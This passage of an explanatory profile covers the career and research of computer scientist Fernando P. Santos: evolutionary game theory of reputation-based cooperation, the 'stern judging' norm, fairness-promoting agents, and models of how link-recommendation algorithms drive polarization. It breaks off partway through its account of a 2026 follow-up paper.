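# Fernando P. Santos: career and research on cooperation, from Lisbon to Amsterdam

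## Career, collaborators and the basic ideas of the research

Fernando P. Santos is a computer scientist who studies how cooperation arises and lasts among people, among software agents, and in groups that mix the two. He is an associate professor at the Informatics Institute of the University of Amsterdam, where, according to his own page, he leads the Prosocial Dynamics Lab. His main tool is evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population when individuals tend to copy more successful individuals. He has used it to study how reputations keep people helping one another, how recommendation and scoring algorithms change the behaviour of the people they rank or connect, and what happens to cooperation when some participants are machines.

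Two other researchers have names similar to his. Francisco C. Santos, his doctoral supervisor, co-wrote many of the papers on reputation with him. He is a full professor in Lisbon, and the University of Lisbon lists him as one of its vice-rectors. Fernando Nobrega Santos is a mathematician who joined the University of Amsterdam's mathematics institute in February 2025 and publishes on brain networks, among other topics. Fernando P. Santos's full surname is Pascoal dos Santos, and the University of Amsterdam lists his publications under both forms.

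### Lisbon

Santos studied at Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, where he earned a master's degree in computer science in 2013 and a doctorate in 2018. His master's thesis was already about group behaviour and dealt with a version of the ultimatum game for more than two players. In the standard game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Santos's *List of publications*, a page he kept while at Princeton, also records an exchange semester at TU Delft. One of his student reports there, from 2012, was on recommender systems, which he later won a large grant to study.

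Francisco C. Santos, Jorge M. Pacheco and Ana Paiva supervised Fernando P. Santos's doctorate. A jury with members from Bristol, Coimbra, Lisbon and Barcelona awarded the thesis, *Dynamics of Reputation and the Self-organization of Cooperation*, a summa cum laude. In the same year, *Nature* published a paper on the same subject by Fernando P. Santos, Francisco C. Santos and Pacheco.

Much of this work was also done at INESC-ID, a Lisbon research institute where a number of Técnico's computer scientists do their research. Santos was a research assistant there in GAIPS, the Group of Artificial Intelligence for People and Society. He was also a member of ATP, an interdisciplinary group. Francisco C. Santos co-headed both groups, and Paiva led the team that GAIPS sent to the field's main conference in 2019. The two affiliations match the two kinds of work in Santos's early publications. Papers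 with Paiva often involve robots and virtual agents, while those with Pacheco and Francisco C. Santos tend to be mathematical models of whole populations.

Santos also ran practical classes in programming and algorithms at Técnico between 2014 and 2017, and he co-supervised a dozen master's students, half of them in 2018. When he won European funding years later, he gave the school part of the credit, recalling in Instituto Superior Técnico's *Project developed by Técnico alumnus receives European funding of 1.5 million euros* that he "was prepared to learn complex new topics efficiently and autonomously".

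### Princeton and Amsterdam

In 2017, while a doctoral student, Santos spent January to March with Tom Lenaerts in the Machine Learning Group of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, and then March to July with the ecologist Simon A. Levin at Princeton. After his doctorate he returned to Levin's laboratory on a postdoctoral fellowship from the James S. McDonnell Foundation. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Postdoctoral fellowship awards in understanding dynamic and multi-scale systems* (2020) describes the foundation's postdoctoral programme for the study of complex systems as supporting mathematical tools and theory without favouring a particular field.

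At Princeton, Santos, a computer scientist, worked in a department of ecology and evolutionary biology, where his colleagues were modelling epidemics and the evolution of animal behaviour. In a 2019 interview about his thesis, for Instituto Superior Técnico's *Thesis by Técnico alumnus is once again awarded*, he said he thought such models could be adapted to societies of artificial agents, to learn how to design agents that sustain cooperation or avoid conflict. He added that more data and computing power would help to compare social norms, but that if contact with robots changes how people behave, data collected beforehand may be of little use. His solution was to combine laboratory experiments on how people treat artificial agents with models of the long-term effects.

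He moved from Princeton to the University of Amsterdam as an assistant professor. He still held that rank in April 2024, when Bennie Mols (2024) described Santos's project on social networks in *How can social media platforms responsibly connect people?* He was later promoted to associate professor.

His group is part of a larger one, Socially Intelligent Artificial Systems (SIAS), which works on AI meant to reduce inequality. According to a vacancy notice on AcademicTransfer, the group's central question is how learning systems can advance society so that people from all parts of it benefit. Santos is also scientific lab manager of the Civic AI Lab, a collaboration between the University of Amsterdam, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, the City of Amsterdam and the Dutch interior ministry. The lab applies AI in education, welfare, the environment, mobility and health, according to ICAI's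 *Civic AI Lab*. Amsterdam Data Science's *Civic AI Lab Launched* reported that it started with five doctoral students, a set of research questions for each of these areas, and Sennay Ghebreab as scientific director.

Santos runs the Prosocial Dynamics Lab, whose *team* page lists two postdoctoral researchers and seven doctoral students. Several of them work on RE-LINK, a project on link-recommendation algorithms, which suggest new connections to users of a social network. The European Research Council gave Santos €1.5 million for the project in September 2023. Roman Chiva Gil studies cooperation among programs that learn by trial and error, the subject of a grant Santos won from the Dutch research council in March 2024. Others study public transport networks, fairness on digital service platforms or, in a project with the bank ING, how people adapt when an algorithm classifies them. Former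 members include Ramona Merhej, whose Lisbon doctorate Santos co-supervised and who went on to DeepMind.

### Prizes and professional service

Most of his honours stem from the thesis. The best known is the 2018 Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award from the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS), which runs AAMAS, the main conference on systems of interacting software agents. IFAAMAS presented the award at the 2019 conference in Montreal. According to IFAAMAS's *Awards*, a supervisor nominates the thesis with three supporting references, and the foundation selects on "originality, depth, impact and written quality, supported by quality publications". These criteria apply to every candidate, and the citation for Santos adds only the thesis title and his supervisors' names. Haifeng Xu was the runner-up that year. Santos later sat on the committee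 that chose the 2022 winner.

The Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence (APPIA) named the same work the best doctoral thesis in AI of 2017–2018. According to APPIA's *Melhor Tese de Doutoramento em Inteligência Artificial 2017-2018*, it presented the prize on 5 September 2019 at the dinner of the national AI conference in Vila Real, along with two honourable mentions for other theses. Santos told Técnico's reporter that the way his thesis connected AI with other disciplines had "weighed heavily" with the jury. INESC-ID also gave him its prize for the best doctoral student of 2018.

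Some of his papers have also won prizes. He was first author of a study of fairness among learning agents that won the best paper award at a 2016 workshop on adaptive and learning agents. *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents*, with Paiva as first author, won a Blue Sky Award at the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A 2019 paper on robot teammates whose words and actions do not match won an interdisciplinary research award at a robotics conference. Filipa Correia was its first author, and Santos was the seventh of ten.

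Santos later received two distinctions for his work as a whole. In 2023, AAAI selected him for its New Faculty Highlights, which included a talk in Washington that February on his research and plans. In March 2025, he became a Scholar of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of machine learning researchers that gives the title to people early in their careers. According to ELLIS unit Amsterdam's *New ELLIS Scholars and Fellows Accepted via the 2024 Amsterdam Unit Nomination* (2025), two existing Fellows score each candidate on scientific excellence, societal impact and relationship to ELLIS. Both must work in a different country from the candidate and hold a different nationality.

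AAMAS is the community Santos has served longest. In a statement from about 2024, he wrote that he had attended every edition since Istanbul in 2015, and he listed his work as a reviewer and as co-organiser of a workshop on adaptive and learning agents from 2020 to 2022. He thought AAMAS was losing ground to general AI conferences such as AAAI and machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, and that it should make more of its mix of game theory, robotics, human–agent interaction and other fields, which those conferences lack. He proposed special sessions to connect these fields and wanted to attract evolutionary biologists, behavioural economists and psychologists. He also asked for scholarships for under-represented groups and informal events, such as lunches, where junior researchers could meet senior ones.

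### How he describes the research

Santos (2023) summarised his research programme in *Dynamics of Cooperation and Conflict in Multiagent Systems*, a one-page paper he wrote for the AAAI talk. He places his work between AI and the study of complex adaptive systems, such as economies or ecosystems, whose many parts keep adjusting to one another. He wants to know how the rules and incentives of single interactions produce the patterns that a population settles into over time.

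Most of Santos's examples concern populations. They include how reputation systems relate to cooperation, how agents programmed with fixed strategies can stabilise fair behaviour, and how recommendation algorithms affect polarisation. At the individual level, he lists encounters between humans and artificial agents, and people who strategically change their behaviour because an algorithm is evaluating them. AI is a subject of study here because algorithms now shape who meets whom and on what terms. It also provides better learning methods for simulating the people and programs in his models.

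### Evolutionary game theory and the donation game

Classical game theory usually studies what a rational player would choose. Evolutionary game theory does not assume rationality. Each individual has a strategy, receives a payoff from interacting with others, and occasionally copies someone who is doing better. In the biological version, strategies spread through offspring instead of imitation. In both versions, a strategy's success depends on the mixture of strategies around it, which changes as individuals copy each other or reproduce.

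The donation game is about the simplest setting in which this leads to trouble. A donor may pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Take *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, and let two people each have one turn as donor and one as recipient. The first player then earns:

| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First player helps** | 5 − 1 = 4 | −1 |
| **First player refuses** | 5 | 0 |

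If both help, each ends up with 4, and if both refuse, each ends up with nothing. But whatever the other person does, refusing leaves a person 1 better off, because helping means giving up 1. If the other helps, refusing yields 5 instead of 4, and if the other refuses, it yields 0 instead of −1. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma.

In a large population that meets in random pairs, where a share *x* of people always help and the rest refuse, a helper earns 5*x* − 1 on average and a refuser earns 5*x*. Refusers therefore earn 1 more however many helpers there are. Under a common rule in such models, people compare themselves with someone chosen at random and copy that person with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is how much more the other person earns. A helper who looks at a refuser then switches with probability 0.73, nearly three times the 0.27 probability that a refuser who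 looks at a helper switches.

For very large populations the standard description of this drift is the replicator equation, in which the share of a strategy grows in proportion to its lead in payoff:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) × (helpers' payoff − refusers' payoff) = −*x*(1 − *x*)

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so helping always declines. If 90% of the population starts as helpers, their share falls to 50% after about 2.2 units of time and to 10% after about 4.4. Over the same period the average payoff, 4*x*, falls from 3.6 to 0.4, even though everyone who switches is copying someone who earns more than they do.

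### Indirect reciprocity

One solution is for the same two people to meet repeatedly, so that each can repay the other in kind. This does little for strangers who meet only once. In indirect reciprocity, reputation sustains cooperation, and a person who helps one individual is later helped by others. Someone who refuses to help still saves 1, but may later miss out on several benefits of 5 when people who have heard about the refusal decline to help.

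A small change to the model shows this. The unconditional helpers are replaced with discriminators, who help everyone except people they know to be bad. A person becomes bad by refusing to help someone good, and stays bad permanently in this simplified version. Refusing to help a bad person does not harm anyone's reputation. Let *q* be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. In a population almost entirely of discriminators, each earns *b* − *c* = 4 per round. A lone refuser, once labelled bad, gets help only from donors who don't know this, and earns (1 − *q*) × 5. The discriminators do better if 4 > 5(1 − *q*), that is, if *q* > 0.2. In general, they do better if *q* > *c*/*b*, meaning that the chance of knowing a recipient's reputation must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. If half of all donors know, a refuser earns 2.5 against the discriminators' 4, so copying now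 favours helping.

Protecting cooperation is easier than starting it, though. When discriminators make up only a share *x* of the population, they waste help on refusers whom they have not heard about, and there are few other discriminators to repay them. Working through the payoffs, they come out ahead only if

*x* > (1 − *q*)*c* / (*q*(*b* − *c*))

With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the threshold is 25%. Discriminators die out if their starting share is below that and take over if it is above. If donors know the reputation nine times out of ten, a starting share of about 3% is enough.

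All of this depends on the generous assumptions that everyone agrees on who is good, nobody makes mistakes, and people lose nothing by reporting what others did. Santos dropped the last assumption in a paper with Pacheco and Francisco C. Santos, *Indirect Reciprocity and Costly Assessment in Multiagent Systems* (2018), in which reporting on others reduces an agent's payoff. Cooperation could still survive, provided agents could anticipate whether their opponents would report them. The rule for assigning labels also matters. If observers labelled everyone who refused to help as bad, discriminators would damage their own reputations whenever they turned away a bad recipient, and other discriminators would then stop helping them.

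## Reputation and simple moral rules: the Lisbon work

Observers need a rule for labelling a donor good or bad, which researchers call a social norm. In the mid-2000s Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched the 256 norms that depend on the donor's action and the current reputations of the donor and recipient. They found eight, now called the leading eight, under which a population of helpers could keep out people with other strategies. They assumed an infinitely large population.

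In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Francisco C. Santos and Chalub (2006) asked which norm would win if norms competed. They simulated 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe had one norm, and strategies that earned more in the donation game spread within the tribe. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict, and the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's. After 9,000 generations, the same norm dominated under every kind of conflict they simulated. They named it stern judging because it combines "implacable punishment" with "prompt forgiving". It does not use the donor's own reputation, although the tribes could have evolved norms that did.

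Stern judging is one of four norms that recur in Santos's papers. The table gives the label that a donor receives under each.

| What the donor does | Image score | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

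The norms differ only in how they treat people who deal with a bad recipient.

### Small communities

*Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) studied populations of 5 to 130 people, a range that includes typical hunter-gatherer communities. In an infinite population, a strategy that earns slightly more always spreads, but in a village of 50, a worse strategy can take over by chance.

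People in the model follow one of four strategies: help everyone, help no one, help only the good (discriminators) or help only the bad (paradoxical discriminators). In the main calculations, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, people who mean to help fail 8% of the time, observers assign the wrong label 1% of the time, and anyone who looks up a reputation misreads it 1% of the time.

New strategies appear so rarely that each newcomer either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arrives. The population is therefore nearly always uniform, so the researchers only had to calculate, for each pair of strategies, how likely a single newcomer using one is to take over a population using the other. These probabilities determine the share of time the population spends with each strategy, which in turn determines the cooperation index, the long-run share of interactions in which the donor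 helps.

Stern judging gave the highest index at every population size. Simple standing came second and did almost as well in large populations, while image score generally did worst. Of the 16 norms that use only the donor's action and the recipient's reputation, 12 others mostly gave an index close to zero.

Simple standing is too lenient towards people who help indiscriminately. If a population contains only discriminators and unconditional helpers, and nobody makes mistakes, everyone has a good reputation and both types earn the same. Unconditional helpers can then become common by chance, and people who never help can exploit them. Some mistakes reduce this problem, because when someone accidentally fails to help and gets a bad reputation, discriminators refuse to help that person and so earn more than unconditional helpers. Shunning is too strict, since discriminators lose their good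 reputation when they refuse to help people with bad ones, and bad reputations spread.

Under stern judging, the population spent about half its time as discriminators and half as paradoxical discriminators, and it cooperated in both states. When everyone is a paradoxical discriminator, everyone has a bad reputation and helps others with bad reputations. Helping a bad person keeps the donor's reputation bad, so the help continues. In the model, the labels good and bad have no meaning beyond how people act on them. This symmetry explains part of stern judging's lead, because paradoxical discriminators did not produce cooperation under any other norm in the study.

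In a second study that year, *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates*, Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2016) dropped the assumption that new strategies are rare. Their model let people switch to a random strategy at rates ranging from almost never to always. Frequent experimenting raised cooperation under simple standing and image score because it kept populations from getting stuck with nobody helping. It lowered cooperation under stern judging, where populations that settled on a single strategy already cooperated well, but stern judging still did best overall.

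### Past reputations and the complexity of norms

The *Nature* paper of 2018 began in late 2013. In *The simple logic of cooperation*, a post about the paper, Santos recalls that Francisco C. Santos and Pacheco suggested the idea for the doctoral application he was preparing. They wanted to know whether it should matter if a bad recipient had also been bad earlier. Santos found the plan fascinating but dreaded the "long and tedious computational analysis" of tens of thousands of norms. He hoped to have results to discuss with Iwasa, who was about to visit Lisbon, but the simulations were not ready in time.

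The number of norms grows quickly with each extra fact. An observer now considers four yes-or-no facts: what the donor did, the donor's reputation, the recipient's current reputation and the recipient's previous one. These combine in 16 ways, and a norm assigns one of two labels to each, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 norms. A donor can use only the three reputations when deciding whether to help. These combine in eight ways, so there are 2^8 = 256 strategies.

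Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, simulated every norm in a population of 50 people who started with random strategies. All three designed the project and wrote the paper, and Fernando P. Santos did the mathematical and numerical analysis. About 0.2% of the norms, or roughly 130, produced a cooperation index above 0.9. Among the 256 norms that ignore past reputations, tested with the smaller set of strategies that also ignore them, the share was higher, at about 2%, but this amounted to only about five norms. Stern judging still sustained high cooperation when people could use the more elaborate strategies, but simple standing no longer did.

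The successful norms had a pattern in common. It concerns recipients whose reputation is the same now as before, whom the paper calls "enduring" good or bad individuals:

- Donors become good if they help an enduring good person, and bad if they refuse.
- Donors who are already good stay good if they refuse an enduring bad person, and become bad if they help.

Simple standing doesn't follow the pattern, because a donor who helps an enduring bad person keeps a good label. Following the pattern doesn't guarantee success. It fixes only 6 of a norm's 16 labels, so 2^10 = 1,024 norms follow it, about eight times as many as passed 0.9.

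What puzzled Santos, according to his post, was that some of the most cooperative norms were easy to state while others needed a long string of conditions. He found a way to measure the difference in the methods that engineers use to simplify logic circuits. The researchers write each norm as a logical expression that is true when the donor deserves a good label, and shorten it as far as possible. The norm's complexity is the number of literals left, a literal being a basic fact or its negation. Let *A* mean that the donor helped, let *R* mean that the recipient is good, and let ¬ mean "not":

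| Norm | The donor is good if | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Image score | *A* | 1 |
| Simple standing | *A* or ¬*R* | 2 |
| Stern judging | (*A* and *R*) or (¬*A* and ¬*R*) | 4 |

By the same count, shunning (*A* and *R*) scores 2. The scale runs from 0, for a norm such as "everyone is good", to 32. Scores depend somewhat on notation, since the researchers allow only expressions that list alternatives joined by "or", and other forms would sometimes be a little shorter.

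Stern judging was the simplest norm with an index above 0.9, and more complex norms did no better. It also needs only simple behaviour from donors, because a discriminator's strategy ("help if *R*") has a single literal. When Santos and colleagues penalised people for using complex strategies, stern judging still promoted cooperation, but the norms that use past reputations no longer did.

People may not find these norms easy or hard in the same order. In their review of the field, *The complexity of human cooperation under indirect reciprocity*, Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2021) cite psychological research in which the number of literals predicted fairly well how easily people learn logical categories. They also call for new experiments on reciprocity itself. The *Nature* paper contains no data on people, but it mentions studies in which infants preferred characters who harmed someone who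 had hindered others. That fits stern judging, although an infant's preference among puppets is quite different from a community's system of reputations.

### When observers disagree

All these results assume that reputations are public, meaning that one bystander judges the donor and everyone else accepts the verdict. Pacheco and colleagues noted in 2006 that this requires people to trust each other's judgements, and that it would not work if individuals held different norms. People in the Lisbon models can misread a reputation, but the shared record stays unchanged for the next person. Private reputations have no shared record, so mistakes can build up.

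Stern judging is especially vulnerable to this. Suppose two observers disagree about a recipient, and a donor helps. The observer who thinks the recipient is good now labels the donor good, and the other labels the donor bad. If the donor refuses, the labels swap, but the observers still disagree. Every disagreement about a recipient therefore becomes a disagreement about a donor, and new mistakes keep adding more. If each observer mislabels a donor with probability *e*, and *D* is the share of cases in which two observers disagree about someone, then after everyone has been judged once more the share is

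*D*′ = *D* + 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*D*)

*D* stops changing only when it reaches ½, however small *e* is. With errors of 1%, observers who start in full agreement hold different opinions of a quarter of the population after about 17 rounds, and eventually they agree no more often than they would by chance.

At that point discriminators give and receive help half the time, so with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1 they earn 2 per round. Someone who never helps also looks good to half the population and earns 2.5. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, reached the same conclusion with a full model in which everyone watches every interaction and makes independent mistakes. Under stern judging, people helped at most half the time, and those who never help could always invade.

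Simple standing copes better because both observers approve when a donor helps, whatever they think of the recipient. In the *Nature* paper's pattern, a good donor who helps a bad recipient must become bad if the recipient's bad reputation is long-standing. This rule protects cooperation when reputations are public, but it lets disagreement spread when they are private. Of the leading eight norms, the four that follow the pattern gave less cooperation in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model than the four that break it.

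If people always act as they intend and errors of judgement are very rare, simple standing keeps out unconditional helpers here only when *b* is less than twice *c*, but the Lisbon studies mostly set *b* at five times *c*. Consistent standing, another of the leading eight, sustains somewhat less cooperation but resists unconditional helpers over a wider range. Its complexity is 7 by Santos's measure, so the case for simple norms is weaker when observers form their own opinions.

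Santos and colleagues accept the objection in their 2021 review. They cite earlier work by Satoshi Uchida and Tatsuya Sasaki on the damage that disagreement does under stern judging, and ask whether complex norms make disagreement more likely. They also discuss ways to restore agreement, such as gossip, an institution that broadcasts reputations, and empathy, which here means judging donors by what the donors believed about the recipient. Empathy keeps observers' disagreements about the recipient from spreading to their judgments of the donor, but working out what someone else believed is demanding. The review leaves open which of these remedies is simple enough for wide use.

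A shared record depends on people reporting to it. The 2018 conference paper *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, by Santos, Pacheco and Santos, also studied costly reporting, with the recipient deciding whether to report what the donor did. Everyone benefits from reports, but each person would rather leave the work to others. If reporting brings no reward, people stop doing it, and people then have no reason to help.

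Again, the solution depends on donors anticipating who will report. Under simple standing, the most common strategy was to help only good people who were likely to report, and to report in turn. People who stay silent then get no help, so reporting leaves them better off. Under stern judging, this strategy tied for most common with its mirror image, in which people help the bad. Cooperation survived under stern judging even when reporters gave up a fifth as much as helpers did and donors misjudged who would report about one time in ten. Under image score and shunning, cooperation never exceeded 20%. Santos and colleagues suggest that online platforms show how often each user has left reviews and make reviewing easy.

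This explains why people might keep up a public record, but not what happens without one. The model also treats all reports as honest, leaving lying and bluffing to later work. The Lisbon models of reputation place each person in a single community, but people belong to several groups at once. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, find that under a range of realistic conditions, concern for reputation in a small group undermines cooperation in a larger one.

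### Agents that promote fairness

The abstract of Santos's seminar at the University of Pennsylvania (Dos Santos, 2023) ends with the prospect of using mathematical biology to design artificial systems that encourage people to help one another. He had started on this in Lisbon with Ana Paiva. *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents* (Paiva, Santos and Santos, 2018) proposed a field called pro-social computing, which would use software agents and robots to encourage people to give something up to benefit others.

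The paper sets out an agenda and reports no experiment. One of its examples is the bystander effect, people's tendency to help less when others are watching. The authors ask whether a robot would count as another bystander or could prompt somebody to act. Their other examples concern fairness and large-scale problems such as climate agreements, where a few well-designed agents might move a population towards cooperation. They warn that the same techniques can serve a few people's interests and harm everyone else's, as with bots that spread misinformation.

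In *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (2019), Santos, Pacheco and colleagues used a model to test the idea about fairness. The model used the group version of the ultimatum game, which Santos had studied since his master's thesis. One player makes an offer to the rest of the group. The offer stands only if enough of them accept, and they then divide it equally.

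The researchers first ran an experiment with 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant stated an offer and the lowest offer they would accept. In groups of ten, the average offer was 26.5% of the sum when one acceptance was enough, and 35.4% when all nine responders had to agree. In groups of five, it rose from 27.9% to 32.8%. Santos, Santos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of Fairness in Groups of Autonomous Learning Agents*, had found that stricter rules had the same effect on programs that learn by trial and error. Even an offer of 35.4% is far from equal shares, since the proposer keeps about 65% and each of the nine responders gets about 4%.

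In the evolutionary model, pro-social individuals offer 60% and reject low offers, while asocial ones offer 10% and accept anything. A third type offers 60% but accepts anything. The population has 100 members who play in groups of ten. When an offer needs five acceptances to pass, nearly everyone ends up asocial. Santos and colleagues then made some members artificial agents that always play the pro-social strategy. With ten of them, more than 80% of the population was pro-social in the long run. The agents give others a successful example to copy and reduce asocial proposers' earnings by rejecting low offers. A mostly asocial population could still be stable with two or six agents, but not with ten.

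In this model, people copy a machine as readily as they copy one another. The experiment could not test that assumption because its participants played only with other people. The authors suggested further experiments with robots and virtual agents.

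## How recommendation and scoring algorithms change behaviour: from Princeton to RE-LINK

At Princeton, Santos moved from studying artificial agents that take part in a game to studying algorithms that influence who meets whom. Social networks suggest new contacts under headings such as "People you may know", often because two users have friends in common. With Simon Levin and Yphtach Lelkes, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, Santos examined how such suggestions affect political opinions in the long run.

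In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) modelled polarization without assuming, as several earlier models had, that people seek out others who agree with them. Their algorithm recommends links using only the structure of the network, not people's opinions, yet opinions still split through what they call "inadvertent echo chambers".

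### How the polarization model works

*Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the model that includes the 2021 recommendation rule as a special case. The equations and parameter values below come from that version. Each person has a set of friends and an opinion on a single topic. The opinion is a number whose sign shows which side the person is on, with zero being neutral. Every round has two stages.

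In the first stage, each person in turn gains one recommended friend and drops an existing one at random, whether or not the two disagree. The swap keeps the number of friendships constant, because people can pay attention to only so many others.

The algorithm chooses the new friend by structural similarity, meaning the number of friends two people share. Someone who shares *n* friends with the user is recommended with probability roughly proportional to *n*^η, where η sets how much mutual friends count. If one candidate shares four friends with the user and another shares one, the two are equally likely to be recommended at η = 0, but the first is four times as likely at η = 1 and sixteen times as likely at η = 2. A small noise term also gives people with no mutual friends a slight chance.

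In the second stage, everyone's opinion changes at once:

new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × average of tanh(0.3*y*) over all friends

Here *y* is a friend's opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, so even an extreme friend has limited influence. A neutral person whose friends are all at 5 moves to 0.09. If a person at 5 has friends evenly divided between 5 and −5, the friends' influences cancel out and the person's opinion shrinks by 1%, to 4.95.

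These values keep opinions between −10 and 10. If the network stays connected and its links are fixed or change at random, everyone ends up on the same side. When the whole population fully agrees, solving the equation gives an opinion of 9.95 or −9.95, so consensus in this model means everyone is equally extreme.

For two camps to last, they need to have few links with each other. Suppose they are equal in size and hold opposite opinions, and a share *f* of each person's friends belongs to the other camp. The camps then settle at *x* and −*x*, where

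*x* = 10(1 − 2*f*) × tanh(0.3*x*)

With no friendships across the divide, *x* is 9.95. It falls to 7.9 if 10% of friendships cross the divide and to 5.6 if 20% do. Above about 27%, the split is unstable, and a small disturbance moves everyone to one side.

Recommendations based on mutual friends reduce the share of friendships that cross the divide. People in the same cluster have many friends in common, so the algorithm connects them, which gives them even more mutual friends within the cluster. People drop friends in other clusters at random and rarely get new ones there. Once clusters are isolated enough, they can settle on opposite sides. In the 2026 version, when recommendations depend mostly on mutual friends, this happens only if η is above 1, meaning that a candidate with twice as many mutual friends is more than twice as likely to be recommended.

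Contact with opponents can also make people hold their views more firmly. Santos, Lelkes and Levin therefore simulated populations in which some people's opinions move closer to those of opponents they meet, while other people's move further away. Connecting people with few friends in common made opinions more moderate in these mixed populations.

The press summary in Princeton University's *Political polarization and its echo chambers* (2021) attributes the echo chambers to people connecting with others of similar opinions, but the study showed that this explanation is unnecessary.

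### What the simulations say about real platforms

The model shows that suggesting friends of friends can be enough to divide a population in which nobody avoids disagreement. It can't show how much any platform has contributed to polarization, because its simulated users accept every recommendation, make no friends in any other way, and hear about the topic only from friends. In the University of Amsterdam's *IAS Review*, Santos says that current applications are likely to favour people with many mutual friends, and he calls for empirical work on more complex recommenders.

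The result does not depend entirely on this equation for opinions. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) used an adaptive voter model, in which people who disagree with a contact either adopt the contact's opinion or find a new contact. Restricting new contacts to friends of friends, instead of allowing anyone with the same opinion, increased polarization and broke the network into many pieces.

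Other assumptions matter more. Bhalla (2021) found in *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* that even a small number of permanent links can significantly limit polarization, though opinions still form several clusters. Many people have relatives or colleagues whom they would not drop at random, so the Princeton model may exaggerate how easily groups separate. According to the literature review in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, Michael Mäs and Lukas Bischofberger found that whether personalization polarizes people depends largely on a model's assumptions about how people influence each other.

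Wang (2023) compared 13 recommendation algorithms on real network data in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*. Some of the algorithms that were better at predicting which links users would accept also reduced conflict more. The opinions came from a model, so the study tests the effect of realistic networks, not whether users change their minds.

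Direct evidence about people is weaker. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found little change in attitudes in experiments on YouTube. But those experiments tested short-term exposure to recommended videos, while the Princeton model describes the slow effect of recommended friends over many rounds. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders, found the best evidence for effects on what people are exposed to, and weaker and less consistent evidence for effects on attitudes. Dantas Franco and colleagues point out that observational data make it hard to tell whether friends agree because they influenced each other, because they chose each other for their views or because they met through mutual friends.

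*Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* partly tested the model's prediction that opposing camps survive when the network can rearrange itself around them, using language models in place of people. Agents that chose their own contacts while discussing politics formed like-minded clusters. When the researchers gave them a random or fixed network instead, one camp came to dominate. These results match the prediction, although the agents chose their contacts without a recommendation algorithm.

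### Collective action and the RE-LINK project

Santos published two other studies from his Princeton period in 2021, both about groups that need their members to cooperate. *Dynamics of informal risk sharing in collective index insurance*, with Pacheco, Francisco C. Santos and Levin, appeared in *Nature Sustainability*. Index insurance pays farmers when a measure such as rainfall crosses a threshold, so a farmer can lose a crop and receive nothing. Insuring a group can help if members share the payouts with those whose losses weren't covered. The study showed that this creates a social dilemma, because each member is better off keeping the money while others share.

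The other, written with Levin and Vítor Vasconcelos, was *Biased perceptions explain collective action deadlocks and suggest new mechanisms to prompt cooperation*, published in *iScience*. Its main result was that underestimating how many others are willing to contribute can be enough to keep people from acting.

RE-LINK, short for Responsible Link-Recommendations in Dynamic Environments, combines Santos's work on networks and cooperation. Its European grant runs for five years, according to the University of Amsterdam. In the project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, Santos aims to work out the long-term effects of link recommendations on society, and then to design recommenders that encourage cooperation and collective action and limit misinformation. These should also perform well in the short term, since a platform is unlikely to adopt a recommender whose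 suggestions users ignore.

In the planned models, which use evolutionary game theory, a recommender changes the network while people's behaviour evolves. Santos plans to test the new algorithms with large simulations, online experiments and real-world data. The experiments are the most relevant to the doubts about the 2021 study, but the results so far are mainly theoretical. CORDIS's *Responsible Link-Recommendations in Dynamic Environments* lists two modelling studies and a perspective article on collective cooperative intelligence.

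The University of Amsterdam advertised three doctoral positions for the project: one on cooperation and collective action, one on radicalization, polarization and misinformation, and one on designing and testing new algorithms. Madhura Pawar works on collective action, according to ELLIS's *The impact of link-recommendation algorithms on collective action dilemmas*. Her project uses games in which a group succeeds only if enough members cooperate, as when a protest needs a minimum turnout or an epidemic slows only once enough people wear masks. The project also covers algorithms that recommend groups, according to the University of Amsterdam.

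### Combining mutual friends and similar opinions

The April 2026 paper, which RE-LINK funded, adds the attraction to like-minded people that the 2021 study left out. A weight, ρ, shifts recommendations from depending only on mutual friends (ρ = 0) to depending only on similarity of opinion (ρ = 1). A second exponent, β, sets how strongly the opinion part favours people with close views, as η does for mutual friends. The researchers averaged their main results over 50 simulations for each setting.

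They first set η and β equal. Either kind of recommendation divided the population if it was strong enough, but the resulting networks differed:

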